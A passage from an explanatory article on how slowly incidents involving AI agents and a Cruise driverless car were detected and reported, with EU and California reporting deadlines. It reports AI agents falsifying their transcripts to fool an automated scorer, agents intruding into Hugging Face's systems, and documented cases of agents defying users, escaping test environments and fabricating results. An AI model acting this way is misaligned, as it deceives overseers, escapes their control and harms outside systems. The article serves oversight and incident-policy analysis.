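It is also unclear whether the monitor would have received accurate records. Many agents aimed to falsify their transcripts to fool the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders ultimately use. Both statements can be true if the investigators and the monitors worked from different records, but outsiders cannot check that. The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which would have helped a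 monitor that read it.

The estimate covers only when the alert would have gone out, and how staff would have responded is a guess. OpenAI had a signal on 27 June that did not prevent the breach two weeks later.

A better test would fix the monitor's settings first and then have outside researchers stage new violations among ordinary runs.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

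Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's behaviour. According to their report, published in January 2024, the car detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have stayed where it was.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Onset | The Cruise car hits the pedestrian |
| First signal | The car detects a collision |
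| Recognition | The car misjudges the type of collision |
| Response | The car pulls over |
| Harm | Injuries from the impact, then further injuries from the dragging |

A faster alarm would not have prevented the dragging. The car could have met a requirement to raise an alarm within half a second of any collision and still pulled over. The right fallback depended on whether a person might be under the car, so the requirement would have had to name that condition. Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape in traffic, but here it caused further injury. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a crash.

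Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. A federal order at the time required companies to report such crashes within a day of learning about them, but Cruise's first reports to the US road-safety regulator left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

### What incident records leave out

Public records seldom allow anyone to calculate a miss rate, because they usually include only incidents that somebody has noticed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation, has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents, such as defying what users wanted, escaping from a test environment or fabricating results. Those 44 could be nearly all such incidents or a small fraction of them.

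The delays in published cases are also a biased sample. They exclude the worst detection failures, which are the violations that nobody ever discovers. Companies may also not think it worth publishing cases in which a monitor stopped the violation within seconds.

Reviewing old logs uncovers some of the missing cases. OpenAI's investigators found that agents first wrote a file to the package service on 20 April, three weeks before the first message. A company could estimate its miss rate by having people check a random sample of runs that raised no alarm, if the logs are complete enough to reveal a violation. METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

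### Legal deadlines for reporting

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. They must report as soon as they have established that the system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. There is also a final deadline:

| Type of incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious incidents in general | 15 days after awareness |
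| A person's death | 10 days after awareness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |

All three reporting periods start when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident, not when it occurs. A provider that takes a year to discover a serious incident can therefore still report it on time, and if the incident is never discovered, no deadline applies.

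Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 73 covers only those systems, so providers also need to check the current timetable for the requirements.

Article 73 does not address internal research models like the one behind the July intrusion, but the incident's dates show how much a reporting deadline depends on the meaning of "aware". With a 15-day limit, awareness on 20 July would make a report due by 4 August. If the on-call staff's findings of 27 June counted as awareness of an incident, the report would have been due by 12 July, while the agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems.

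California's law on frontier AI models, in force since January 2026, also starts its reporting deadlines at discovery. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
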